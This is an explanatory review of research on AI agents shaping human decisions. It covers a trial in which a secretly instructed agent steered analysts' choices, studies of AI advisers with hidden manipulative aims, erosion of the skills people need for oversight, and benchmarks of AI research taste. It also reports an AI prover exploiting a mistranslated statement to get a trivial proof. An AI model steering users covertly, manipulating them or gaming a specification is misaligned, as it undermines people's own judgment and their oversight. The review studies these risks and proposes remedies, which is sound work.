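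Four analytical decisions and the final recommendation each had two defensible options. For each analyst and decision, a coin flip that the analyst did not know about set which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to treat that option as its own view, raise it at the relevant point and make the strongest case the data allowed. The agent could not lie, invent data or hide unwelcome results, and it could change its position if the evidence clearly went against it.

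| Analytical decision | The two options | Analysts who chose the option their agent favoured |
|---|---|---|
| What "productivity" means | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How much each farm counts | Every farm equally, or in proportion to its production | 90% |
| How to compare farms | Difference in differences, or an adjusted comparison of levels | 82% |
| Which farms the estimate covers | Those enrolled in the service, or the full membership | 81% |

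A competent analyst could choose either option. Suppose an adviser persuades farmers to use more fertiliser, which raises yield per hectare by 6% and costs by 5%. The rise in yield per hectare is well above the board's threshold, but yield per dollar rises by only about 1%. A farmer with little land might care about yield per hectare, and a farmer in debt about yield per dollar.

The weighting can matter nearly as much. If nine small farms produce 10 tonnes each and gain 6%, while one large farm produces 110 tonnes and gains 1%, the average gain is 5.5% if each farm counts equally and about 3.3% if farms are weighted by production. Equal weights suit a cooperative that wants to help most of its members, and production weights suit one that wants a larger total harvest.

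An estimate for the enrolled farms measures what the service did for those that chose it. An estimate for the full membership is closer to what the board would get by extending the service, but it requires guessing how the service would affect farms that never joined. If the 40% of farms that enrolled gained 5% and the others would gain 2%, the average across all members would be 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.2%.

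Difference in differences subtracts the change on farms outside the service from the change on farms inside it. If yields rose by 7% on enrolled farms and 3% elsewhere, the estimated effect is 4 percentage points. This removes the effect of lasting differences, such as better soil, but assumes that both groups would have changed at the same rate without the service. An adjusted comparison of levels avoids that assumption by comparing the farms' productivity directly. It corrects for recorded differences, such as size, but not for unrecorded ones, such as the farmer's skill.

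The choice of comparison method is mainly technical, since both methods can be used to estimate the same quantity. The other three analytical decisions change which quantity is estimated, so they are part of problem formulation. The board's request was underspecified in the same way as the hospital manager's "fix it".

### What the coin flips settled

Overall, the analysts chose the option their agent favoured on 86% of the analytical decisions. If the agent had had no influence, the figure would have been about 50%, because the coin would have matched the analysts' own preference half the time.

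Herdagdelen and colleagues measured how much the coin flip changed the share of analysts choosing a given option. Across the four decisions, the effect was 72 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 60 to 83. For example, the effect would be 72 points if 86 of 100 analysts chose yield per hectare when the agent favoured it, and 14 of 100 did so when the agent favoured yield per unit of cost. If nobody chose an option just to oppose the agent, the coin flip determined 72% of the choices. The analysts determined the other 28%, and half of those matched the coin flip by chance, so 86% of all choices matched it.

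The agent's lean had a smaller direct effect on the recommendation. According to 新智元, 54% of analysts recommended extending the service when their agent favoured this, and 36% when it favoured stopping. The estimated effect of 17 percentage points was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.069). The lean also seemed to make analysts 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate, but that result was even less certain (*p* = 0.110). Each analyst made only one recommendation, so the trial had far less data on recommendations than on analytical decisions.

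The analysts had formal authority over the recommendation, but much of the real authority lay in earlier analytical choices, which the coin had influenced. Each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, and once the estimate existed, the board's threshold left little to decide. The leans on the analytical decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or stop the service, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so the 82% needs confirmation on new participants.

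Having a view beforehand only partly protected analysts from deferring to the agent. In 38 cases an analyst stated a preference before the agent did. When the agent then disagreed, 60% of the analysts switched, compared with 6% when it agreed. One analyst who switched had spent more than 40 minutes reading the background and writing a plan. Claude argued for a different option on two of the decisions, and the analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation".

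Afterwards, the analysts explained each choice without access to the conversation. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, but 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. When asked whose recommendation it was, 52% rated it as more their own than the agent's. They also rated their confidence in it from 0 (a coin toss) to 100 (they would stake their professional reputation on it). Those who had followed every lean averaged 71, and those who had resisted at least once averaged 73. A board that asked the analysts how confident they were, or why they had chosen a method, would have learned almost nothing about the agent's influence.

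### Persuasion or going along

The analysts may have weighed the agent's argument and found it convincing, or they may have accepted it because they had no strong view and wanted to get on with the work. These results fit either explanation, and Herdagdelen and colleagues leave both open.

Analysts who repeated the agent's arguments were not necessarily persuaded by them. The questionnaire asked for reasons, and someone who had gone along without much thought would probably give the ones they had just read. The conversations provide better evidence of going along. KIberblick reports that on 39% of the decisions the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, and that the agent seldom explained why a competent person might choose the other option.

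Going along was also sensible because no real farm depended on the result, and an analyst who sees two defensible options has little reason to argue. People might resist more in their own field, where a bad recommendation could damage their careers. But real work brings deadlines and requests from several agents at once, which make quick agreement more likely.

A person can be persuaded without judging independently. An analyst who hears a good argument for yield per hectare and agrees has thought about the choice, but if the coin had landed the other way, the analyst could just as easily have heard a good argument for yield per unit of cost. The board would get the same analysis whether the analyst was persuaded or indifferent, but the difference matters for choosing a remedy, because hearing the other side could help only an analyst who is weighing the arguments.

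The analysts' silence about the agent may not be unique to AI. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents listings with manipulated prices. The estate agents averaged seven to nine years' experience, yet the listed price shifted their valuations as much as it shifted undergraduates'. The students admitted this, while the professionals largely denied it and credited the property's features and their own judgment. Expertise may make it easier to give a good reason for a choice that had another cause.

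### How far the trial can be trusted

A trial of fifty people is enough to establish the main effect, since even the low end of the effect's confidence interval is 60 points. The Chinese news site IT之家 reports in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect. But a trial this small could easily miss a moderate difference between groups, so it can't identify who resists the effect.

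The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, so early results could have influenced the choice of analysis. This probably matters little for the 86%, which is a simple count. Even if those 17 people had followed the agent every time, the other 33 would have done so on roughly 79% of their decisions. The borderline results on the recommendation deserve more caution.

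A larger limitation is that the researchers told the agent to take a side. An ordinary agent might present both options or state its preference less firmly, but it would still have a preference. When the researchers didn't assign the agent a side, it consistently preferred the same five options, choosing them in 91% of runs. The trial measures how far analysts follow an agent that argues for one option, but how hard the agent would argue for its own preferences unprompted is unknown.

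The work done with the agent was also technically better. Eleven other analysts did the task without AI, and six of them (55%) made serious errors of method or code, compared with three of the 50 (6%) who used Claude Code. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with the agent. But according to 新智元, these 11 had chosen to work without AI, so they may have differed in skill or effort from the people who accepted it, and we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the agent. If much of it did, banning agents would give analysts more control over the judgment calls, but the board would get more invalid results.

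### An honest agent and a covert adviser

Sabour and colleagues tested advisers with hidden aims in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, first released in 2025. Their 233 participants made financial and emotional decisions, such as what to buy or how to handle a conflict, after talking to one of three AI agents. One agent aimed to benefit the user, another had a hidden objective of steering the user towards a worse option, and a third had a similar hidden objective and a set of psychological tactics. People who talked to either manipulative agent moved towards the harmful options more often than those who talked to the helpful agent, though the tactics added little to the effect.

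In that experiment one option was worse for the user, so an outsider could tell that following the adviser was a mistake. In the farm trial no option was wrong, and the agent told no lies. The tasks and measures were too different to show which agent had more influence, but users need different protection in the two cases. A company can train a model not to deceive, or search its conversations for false claims, and either might work against the covert adviser. Neither would have changed anything in the farm trial, and a reviewer looking for errors would have found nothing wrong with the choice of yield per hectare.

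An agent's honesty is therefore not enough to ensure that the hospital manager makes the decision. An agent that sincerely argues for counting late cancellations as missed appointments can determine the definition as effectively as a deceptive one.

### One lean, many users

When each analyst's agent favours an option at random, the errors and preferences roughly cancel out across a profession. In ordinary use, thousands of people may consult the same model. Suppose 100 hospitals ask it how to measure missed appointments, the model always favours the same definition, and managers follow it as often as the analysts did. About 86 hospitals would adopt that definition. Anyone comparing the hospitals' reports would see 86 managers agreeing, though much of that agreement would have come from one model.

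According to IT之家, the researchers warn of this kind of false consensus and its effect on the independence of AI safety reviews. A laboratory might have three teams assess the same model with the same agent's help, and count their agreement as three separate judgments. The many-analyst studies found the opposite problem, with competent teams reaching different answers. This was inconvenient, but readers could see from the disagreement that something in the question was still open.

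The example probably overstates the effect, since an agent with a default preference may not argue for it as the trial's agent did. Users can also limit the influence of an agent's preferences by leaving less to its discretion. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) studies agents that present results in line with their prior beliefs. In one experiment, agents with neutral instructions analysed medical data on a harmful exposure. The researchers then wrote two more explicit versions of the task. The first asked for the total causal effect of the exposure on disease, and the second also pointed out that follow-up visits and medication came after the exposure.

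Those details matter because people harmed by the exposure may take more medicine, so comparing only people on the same medication can hide some of the harm. The paper concludes that framing effects may shrink when users know which analysis is right and signal it clearly. This would not have helped the cooperative's board before it decided what it meant by productivity, and it does little for a manager who doesn't know that a definition is needed.

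### Does using agents erode the skills that oversight needs?

The farm trial lasted about an hour, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the longer-term problem is worse, because using agents weakens the abilities people need to oversee them. They start from what Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. As a system does more of the work, its operator gets less practice and knows less about the situation, and so is least prepared when intervention matters most.

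An agent's user has to pursue their own goal, approve actions, check results and try to foresee consequences, while the agent produces material faster than they can read it. Under that load, people turn to shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite developers who treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or who assume that code is correct because it passes its tests. As people seek less evidence and have fewer occasions to compare perspectives, their skills in doing so may decline, and beginners may never acquire them. Developers also use human feedback to train models, so overseers' poor judgments could shape later models.

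The argument is plausible, but much of its evidence is indirect, drawn from older automation, chatbots and developers' accounts of working with coding agents. One early study found decreased brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that does not show that analysts lose the ability to judge a statistical method. Much of the other research concerns overreliance, which can happen on the first day, without any loss of skill.

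In a study of mammography readers described by The Transmitter, fifty professionals interpreted cases with and without computer-aided detection, and the six most skilled were significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used it. That is a danger for oversight, but these readers still had their skill, since they did better without the tool. To show that skill erodes, researchers would have to test people's unaided judgment before and after months of work with agents, and compare them with similar people who had worked without agents.

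Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often than new ones. This is slight evidence to the contrary, though we can infer little from it about how well experienced users would judge a choice on their own.

### Remedies and how much they ask of people

Most of the proposed remedies for deferral are reasonable guesses. The simplest is for people to write down their own view before consulting the agent. An early suggestion pulls later judgments towards it, an effect that psychologists call anchoring and that Tversky and Kahneman described in 1974. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people were more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they saw it before forming their own. In the farm trial, for 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position.

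The trial did not test this remedy, but the 38 cases with a prior view offer some evidence. In those cases, the agent's lean changed the final choice by 53 points, compared with 72 points across all the analytical decisions. The difference could be chance, and people who volunteer a view may already be more confident. Even if stating a view caused the whole difference, most of the agent's influence remained. A written view may be more useful as a record. The analyst who spent 40 minutes on a plan could at least see that it had changed, whereas someone who started with no view had nothing to compare with the final choice.

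Having the agent make the best case for both options addresses the one-sidedness of the trial's agent more directly. Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest either this or having the agent ask for the user's view first. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, thinks a carefully written instruction file could make an agent state its choices and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. Neither source tests whether people then decide more independently. An agent presenting both cases would still choose their order and wording, and it might argue better for the side it prefers. The user would also have twice as much to read.

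Turner also wants to know how the conclusion would change under the alternatives before he puts his name on an analysis. An agent could work this out with little computation. Four decisions with two options each give 16 analyses, and if the gain is above 4% in all of them, the board can stop worrying about those decisions. If the gain is below 3% in half of them, somebody has to decide what productivity means. The user should ask for the alternatives explicitly, since the agent may make the same choices on every run.

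None of this helps with choices the user never sees. To show users those choices, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) built a chat panel called Sidecar, described in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, a study from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto. Sidecar sits beside the main conversation, reads what the agent is doing, lists decisions the agent has made without being asked, and suggests directions to explore. In the paper's example, someone building a web app for a shared meal asks the agent to add a way of assigning dishes and, while the agent works, asks Sidecar for other ways to do it. Sidecar can't change the work, so people can discuss half-formed ideas without the agent acting on them.

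The design came partly from interviews with 12 people who used agents every day. Ten of them often watched the agent to catch mistakes, and one had stopped a run after noticing that the agent was looking in the wrong folder. But they mostly found the records of the agents' reasoning hard to follow. One participant without a technical background said of the agent, "I basically trust it."

Sixteen people then did tasks, including making a prototype web app and generating a video, with and without Sidecar. With Sidecar, they noticed decisions their prompts had left open, which they would otherwise have found only in the finished product. They felt more involved, considered options they would not have thought of, and spent less time switching away from the task. They also reported a higher mental workload. Some of it came from thinking about the problem, which they welcomed, but some came from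 interpreting Sidecar's suggestions and relating them to the main conversation, especially when a suggestion was too many steps ahead.

This evidence is better than the evidence for the other remedies, although it is mostly about what people noticed and felt. Pu, Cai and colleagues did not use hidden leans, so their results can't show whether people who saw a decision went on to make it independently. The farm trial gives some reason to doubt that they did, because its analysts remembered most of their decisions and followed the agent anyway. Sidecar also adds another AI system, which chooses which decisions to show. If it runs on the same model as the agent, it might overlook the same alternatives.

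Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add deliberate pauses at important points. They also want organisations to train overseers to recognise fatigue, and to rotate them before their attention fails. These measures take time that agents are supposed to save. At five minutes each, writing down a view on the four analytical decisions would have added 20 minutes to the analysts' work, most of the 25-minute gap between those who used the agent and those who didn't.

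The hospital manager can't do this for every choice, but could do it for the definition of a missed appointment and the measure of success. KIberblick reports that the researchers advise teams to settle which decisions need a person's judgment and to set aside time for them. It also suggests recording which alternatives the agent proposed and which ones the person examined. If the board received this record with the manager's signature, it could see whether anyone had considered the other definition.

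## Can AI systems choose good research questions themselves?

A hospital board might want its manager to decide what counts as a missed appointment because the manager has the authority to do so, or because managers choose better than agents do. The first reason doesn't depend on how good agents are, but an arrangement based only on the second would end if agents became as good at choosing as people. Burgelin and colleagues rely on the second reason when they leave the definition of problems to researchers. Most of the evidence on whether people still choose better comes from scientific research, where choosing problems is a recognised skill.

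### Where the question came from

*From Formulation to Articulation* sorts research into three levels by who supplied the decisive formulation, regardless of how old or difficult the problem is. The hospital's agent could work at any of these levels.

| Level | What the person supplies | What the AI system supplies | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-formulated | A specific problem | A solution | The manager asks whether text reminders reduce missed appointments |
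| AI-refined | A field, a broad aim or a first question | A narrower or different question that changes the direction of the work | The manager asks why patients miss appointments, and the agent proposes studying why letters don't reach them |
| AI-originated | Broad guidance about the field | The question and a case for its novelty and importance, before anyone selects it | The manager asks for something worth studying in the clinic, and the agent proposes a question and argues for it |

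An AI system that restates a person's problem, or adds a motivation afterwards, has not originated the question.

The paper applies this scale to 24 recent AI-assisted results in information theory, the mathematics of communication and data compression, and rates all 24 as human-formulated. AI systems found counterexamples and wrote whole proofs, but people had posed or selected the problems. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis with AI in November 2026 belongs at the same level, since Bernhard Riemann posed the problem in 1859. These cases are better evidence of how mathematicians use AI than of what it can do, because many of the 24 results settle a known conjecture, which a person must already have posed, and researchers may be reluctant to disclose that an AI system thought of their question.

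The scale also doesn't indicate who approved the question. *HLER* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a group of agents that takes an economics study from raw data to a draft paper, stopping twice for a person to select the question and to decide whether to publish. The agents inspect the data before proposing questions. With this step, 69 of 79 proposed questions (87%) were feasible, compared with 34 of 82 (41%) when the model knew only the dataset's name and general field. Without the inspection, the most common fault was a question about a variable that the data did not contain.

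In the main example, a researcher asked for a labour economics study of rural women in China. The system proposed eight questions, and the researcher selected the one it had ranked first, whether more education reduces the gender gap in occupations. The study is therefore AI-refined, and a person formally controlled the question. But someone who deferred to the system would have made the same choice, and Zhu and Wang did not test whether people selected better questions than the system would have. Later revision could not do much for a dull question either. An AI reviewer's average score for novelty rose only from 5.2 to 5.5 out of 10 between the first and final drafts, while its score for clarity rose from 4.3 to 6.4.

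### An agent that formulated its own questions

Fujimura had an AI agent choose the research question. In each of five runs, a person set the research area in one or two sentences, and the agent, running on GPT-6.1 Sol, did the rest without any research advice. Nobody chose among its questions or left out the disappointing papers.

However, besides a research area, the set-up gave the agent about 7,300 words of general instructions and a 2,400-word procedure for formulating a question. The agent first wrote down three ideas and marked them as obvious. Then it listed at least six technologies that had become possible since about 2024, worked out what each allowed people to do, and looked for people outside computer science who needed it to make some judgement. From these it wrote at least 12 more questions.

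The agent put each question through six checks. It checked whether the study needed the new technology, whether anyone had already applied that technology to the problem, and whether the answer simply followed from the definitions. It also checked whether public data could confirm the results, whether it could access the technology, and whether each possible answer would change somebody's decision. A different model then criticised the best five questions, and the agent selected one by adding up its own scores for impact, novelty, non-obviousness, generality and unpredictability. The criticism changed how the agent measured or compared things in every run, but never changed which question it selected.

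The five runs produced 77 candidates, all about society or the environment. The agent discarded most of them because it could not use the technology, had no public data to check the answer, had defined terms in a way that assumed the result, or found that earlier researchers had done the work. In one run, the second-highest-scoring idea was to test whether sound-separation software preserves faint bird calls. The agent dropped this idea because it couldn't get the software, a reason unrelated to the quality of the question.

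| Question the agent chose | Answer in the final paper |
|---|---|
| Can yearly satellite data pick out gains and losses of tree cover? | The corrections under test did not consistently help |
| How much do published temperature forecasts reveal about the chance that several places pass a threshold together? | Forecasts for single places leave a wide range of possible answers |
| Should surveyors return to the same places to track changes in crop diversity? | Returning gave much smaller errors than visiting new places, but predicting no change was more accurate than either |
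| How should mapmakers allocate training points so that small wetlands show up? | One method found more of them in the planned test, but the gain did not carry over reliably to other projects |
| Does satellite data help to match wetlands that have similar water conditions? | The study did not establish any benefit, because scrambled data changed the results about as much |

These are real questions with honest answers, but probably not important ones. Two AI reviewers from other companies gave the papers average scores of 5.4 and 4.1 out of 10 and judged them to be at or near the level of a workshop, which is less selective than a main conference. They rated the questions themselves at 3.2 and 3.4 out of 5. In 19 of their 20 reviews, they thought a reader could partly have guessed the main result from the study's setup. The sample is small, at five runs with one model, and Fujimura changed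 which five runs would count after seeing three of the results. He plans a human evaluation.

The 13 development runs show how much influence the person still had. When the instructions set the field as computer science, the agents mostly studied computer systems and AI tools. In one run, seven of 15 candidates concerned compression, storage, caching or duplicated data, apparently because the instructions had limited the agent's own storage and computing time. Fujimura then removed the field and added a sentence suggesting societal problems, and 14 of the next 15 candidates concerned such problems. Other instructions changed at the same time, so the added sentence may not fully explain the shift. Although these studies come close to the AI-originated level, a person who chose none of the questions largely determined what they were about. A hospital manager who told an agent to look for savings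 would probably get very different proposals from one who told it to look for neglected patients.

### Choosing experiments

Research taste is skill at judging which problems and experiments are worth pursuing. Judgment about experiments is easier to test than judgment about problems, because experiments produce results within hours or days. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) fixed the problem in each of eight AI research tasks and measured how well models designed experiments and interpreted the results. Models described their experiments in words, and the same separate coding agent carried them out for every participant, so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each task became the standard. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, a chip for training AI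 models.

The main score compares how much computing the expert and the model needed to reach the same result. If the expert used 40 hours of computing and the model used 20, the model's score is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, scoring 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) at about a thirtieth of the cost of a human attempt. Since December 2025, the leading models' scores have doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before.

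The quality of the final result has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. Models now reach an expert's result much sooner, but the results they can achieve with the whole budget haven't improved nearly as quickly. They also remained worse than the experts at judging whether a result was significant. In the strongest human runs, the experts first measured how much scores varied between identical attempts, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

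Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas, but found no component that was absent from the existing literature in 540 submissions from the models or in about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. The human experts' submissions contained no new components either, so this doesn't show that people are more inventive under these conditions.

TasteVal's tasks come with a clear score to improve, which problem formulation usually lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's result fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. They also note that they did not measure the ability to pick problems worth solving. If that ability improves more slowly, a forecast based on the three-month doubling would overestimate the pace of AI progress.

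In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six models read seven new papers about language processing and proposed 415 small follow-up experiments of their own. A separate agent attempted all of them, including those the proposers had ranked last, so that the rankings could be compared with the results. AI auditors judged 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of these also went beyond the original paper in a way that few researchers would have thought of. About 5% of the experiments that ran opened a new direction.

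The agents were better at producing experiments than at choosing between them. Their top choice matched the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would have, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than taking the experiment the agent had written first. A person who can tell which of five proposals matters most would still help, if the AI auditors' judgement of value can be trusted.

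### Agreement with people as a standard

Nobody can measure a research problem's importance directly, so tests of problem choice usually compare AI systems with people. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the literature of four computing fields up to the end of 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with papers that people published in 2026. Because researchers rarely have the same idea either, the benchmark uses how often the human papers match one another as its baseline. The agents scored about 18% of this baseline.

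The agents matched people's problems and reasons much more often than their methods and plans, and Zhong and colleagues conclude that agents struggle less with what to work on than with how to pursue it. This may overstate how well agents choose problems. In machine learning systems, for example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched the problems of fewer than 2% of the human papers, whereas other human papers matched 28%. A group of 300 proposals cannot cover all of the more than 5,000 papers, but larger groups raised the match rate only slightly. Several of the six models were small or inexpensive, so the leading models might do better.

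A larger problem is that matching a human idea may not be a sign of quality. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas, but expert reviewers gave its proposals the lowest average rating, 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer and received 46.9, close to the human papers' 49.5. Matches were still somewhat informative, since reviewers thought proposals with no human counterpart were less likely to succeed. The reviewers did not know who had written each proposal, but they guessed correctly that 86% of the proposals came from AI, which could have influenced their ratings.

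Experts' preferences between proposals offer a more direct comparison. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built TASTE, a benchmark of 92 pairs of AI safety proposals, as part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. Experienced researchers said which proposal they preferred, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the benchmark includes only preferences they held with strong confidence. Claude Fable 5 agreed with these preferences 60% of the time, but with only 92 pairs the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so it may have done little better than chance. Human researchers would agree an estimated 77% of the time, which leaves disagreement on nearly a quarter of the pairs even after the discussion and filtering. A commenter in the online discussion of *TASTE* objected that the judges had too few resources to form a considered opinion.

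Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, asked eight models 80 questions about what a research project should do next. Each question paired a direction that the project's authors had recommended with a plausible one from a similar paper. The models saw each pair in both orders and picked the authors' direction both times in 45% to 67.5% of cases, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. In a small pilot, ten people picked the authors' direction 61% of the time, but they saw each pair only once, so their figure isn't comparable with the models' figures.

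In 80% of the pairs, the authors' direction resembled the project description more closely than the alternative did. Software that simply picked the direction with the closer wording, without assessing whether the research was worthwhile, would therefore have scored 80%, higher than every model. Trehan and Chopra do not treat the authors' choice as correct, and they accept that the alternative could be better.

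Judging an agent by how often it agrees with people can't show when its choices are better than theirs. Researchers choose problems partly for their importance, but also because they have the equipment, the funding or a student who needs a thesis. If a whole field neglects a question, an agent that raises it gets no credit. Suppose the hospital tested its agent against the problems that past managers had chosen, and those managers had always worked on filling empty slots. If the agent pointed to untreated patients instead, it would fail the test, and the board might conclude that it had poor judgement.

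Agreement, whether low or high, is therefore weak evidence about whether people should keep choosing the questions or could safely leave the choice to agents. A fairer test would be to pursue both people's choices and agents' choices and compare the results. Kanke pursued only small experiments that agents had proposed. For large problems, the comparison could take years, and people would still have to decide which results mattered.

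### What the laboratories say about direction

Companies that use agents to develop AI say that choosing the direction is the part people still do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that people at the company give Claude a goal but no longer need to give it the method, and that its judgement about which goals to choose still has large gaps. Even when Anthropic's agents ran a safety research project from start to finish, people had chosen the problem and the scoring.

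The company sees early signs that the gap is closing. It selected 129 moments from research sessions in which a person had taken an unhelpful direction. It then showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's or the person's next step was better. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

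Anthropic had picked moments when the person's choice could be improved on. At 127 other moments, when the person had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. In a session with equal numbers of both kinds of moment, a model that scored 64% on the first and 20% on the second would win 42% of the comparisons. The trend between models is more informative than either figure, but it concerns the next step in an investigation that somebody has already chosen.

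Anthropic describes three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls, perhaps because more computing power and data don't produce the judgement of a great researcher. In the second, AI systems do most of the development while people set directions and judge results. In the third, AI systems design their own successors, and people mostly oversee and verify the work. Anthropic considers the first unlikely and thinks its evidence points towards the second, but it does not rule out the third, because research taste may be another ability that models lack at first and later acquire.

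It also argues that AI development would keep accelerating even if AI systems lacked good research taste, because most progress is incremental. Each person would then direct far more work, so each choice of question would have larger consequences, and they would have less time to make it.

OpenAI described a similar division of labour in September 2026, when it announced that it had built an automated "research intern". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) reports that by mid-August, OpenAI's researchers were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *OpenAI details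 how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist warned of new dangers and called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

These are the companies' own descriptions, but an outside assessment is consistent with them. Kanke cites a study by METR, an independent evaluator, of agents inside four leading laboratories. The study found no evidence that any of the laboratories relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. That was the position in 2026, and OpenAI's target for 2028 suggests this may change.

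### The pull towards measurable problems

AI tools can change which questions people ask long before anyone lets an agent choose. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) warns of the McNamara fallacy, in which an institution measures what is easy to measure, ignores everything else, and eventually treats it as unimportant. Machine learning needs a number to optimise and usually a lot of data, so scientists who want to use it have a reason to look for problems that offer both.

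Their example is the search for a solid material to carry charge inside a battery. Software can propose materials with almost any property a scientist specifies, whether or not that property is the one holding the field back. Somebody has to decide which one is, and it could be how well the material conducts, how stable it is where it touches other parts, or whether a factory can make it.

Bisht and colleagues cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers by Hao and others. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and received almost five times as many citations, but AI adoption was associated with a 4.6% fall in the range of topics studied. The fall is modest, and the scientists who took up AI may already have worked in crowded fields with plenty of data, which would explain part of the pattern. Even so, a scientist who can triple their output by choosing a measurable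 problem will be tempted to do so.

Letting agents choose the question may not remove this pull. In four of Fujimura's five runs, the agent chose a study based on the same kind of satellite data, and the last two used the same inventory of American wetlands, although no run had access to the others. The procedure required public data for checking the answers. This requirement is sensible, because without such data nobody could tell whether the agent was right, but it also excludes every question for which such data do not exist.

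Using several different models might not widen the range much either. Bisht and colleagues found that 12 leading models from four providers converged on similar hypotheses in two natural sciences. On one of Kanke's seven papers, the four larger models all proposed the same check first, both when working alone and in teams.

The hospital's booking system records every patient who misses an appointment but not those who gave up trying to get one. An agent that can propose only questions it can check against those records would never suggest studying the patients who gave up, so a manager who picks from the agent's list would not be offered that question.

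## What can go wrong after people have set the question?

Even when people choose a question well, an agent can answer a different one. The risk is lowest in mathematics, where a computer can check an answer against the exact wording of the question.

### When a computer can check the answer

A formal proof is one that has passed an exhaustive check, usually by computer, against the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). People used to write such proofs by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about how densely spheres can be packed, took about 20 work-years. In 2026 it became practical for AI systems to write formal proofs, mostly in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker.

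*Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) proposes that a person should check the question and leave checking the answer to software. For example, Fermat's last theorem fits on one line, but its proof is far too long for most people to audit. Once software has checked a proof, someone who wants to rely on it needs to understand only the statement, its definitions and its assumptions. They don't need to trust the author, which matters when the author is an AI system.

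The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 is an extreme case, because people could accept the result without understanding the argument. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, made the proof with Claude and released it as about 17 million lines of Lean code with no human-readable paper. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), confirming that the statement was right, that the code compiled and proved exactly this statement, and that several independent checkers accepted the proof. The statement came from Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics, where experts had already vetted it, so the question didn't depend on Alpöge's code.

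But a valid proof can prove the wrong theorem. Fermat's last theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a mistaken version that covers all natural numbers. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so this version is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake does little harm, since Lean would reject any proof of the false statement. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous. If someone tried to exclude zero but accidentally required *a* to be greater than 0 and less than 1, no whole number would qualify, and Lean would accept a trivial proof. Miranda considers a wrong statement with a valid proof worse than no proof.

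In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved Paul Erdős's problem 124 in Lean. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős's problems, pointed out in the Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025) that Erdős had asked two versions, and that the proof appeared to settle only the easier one. Terence Tao, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, explained that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, and that without it the problem followed from a known result. Bloom speculated that Erdős had miswritten the problem. If so, the proof answered the question Erdős wrote down but not the one he meant, and checking the code could not have revealed this. In problem 480, the error was in the translation into Lean, and Aristotle exploited it to find a trivial proof, according to the mathematician John Baez.

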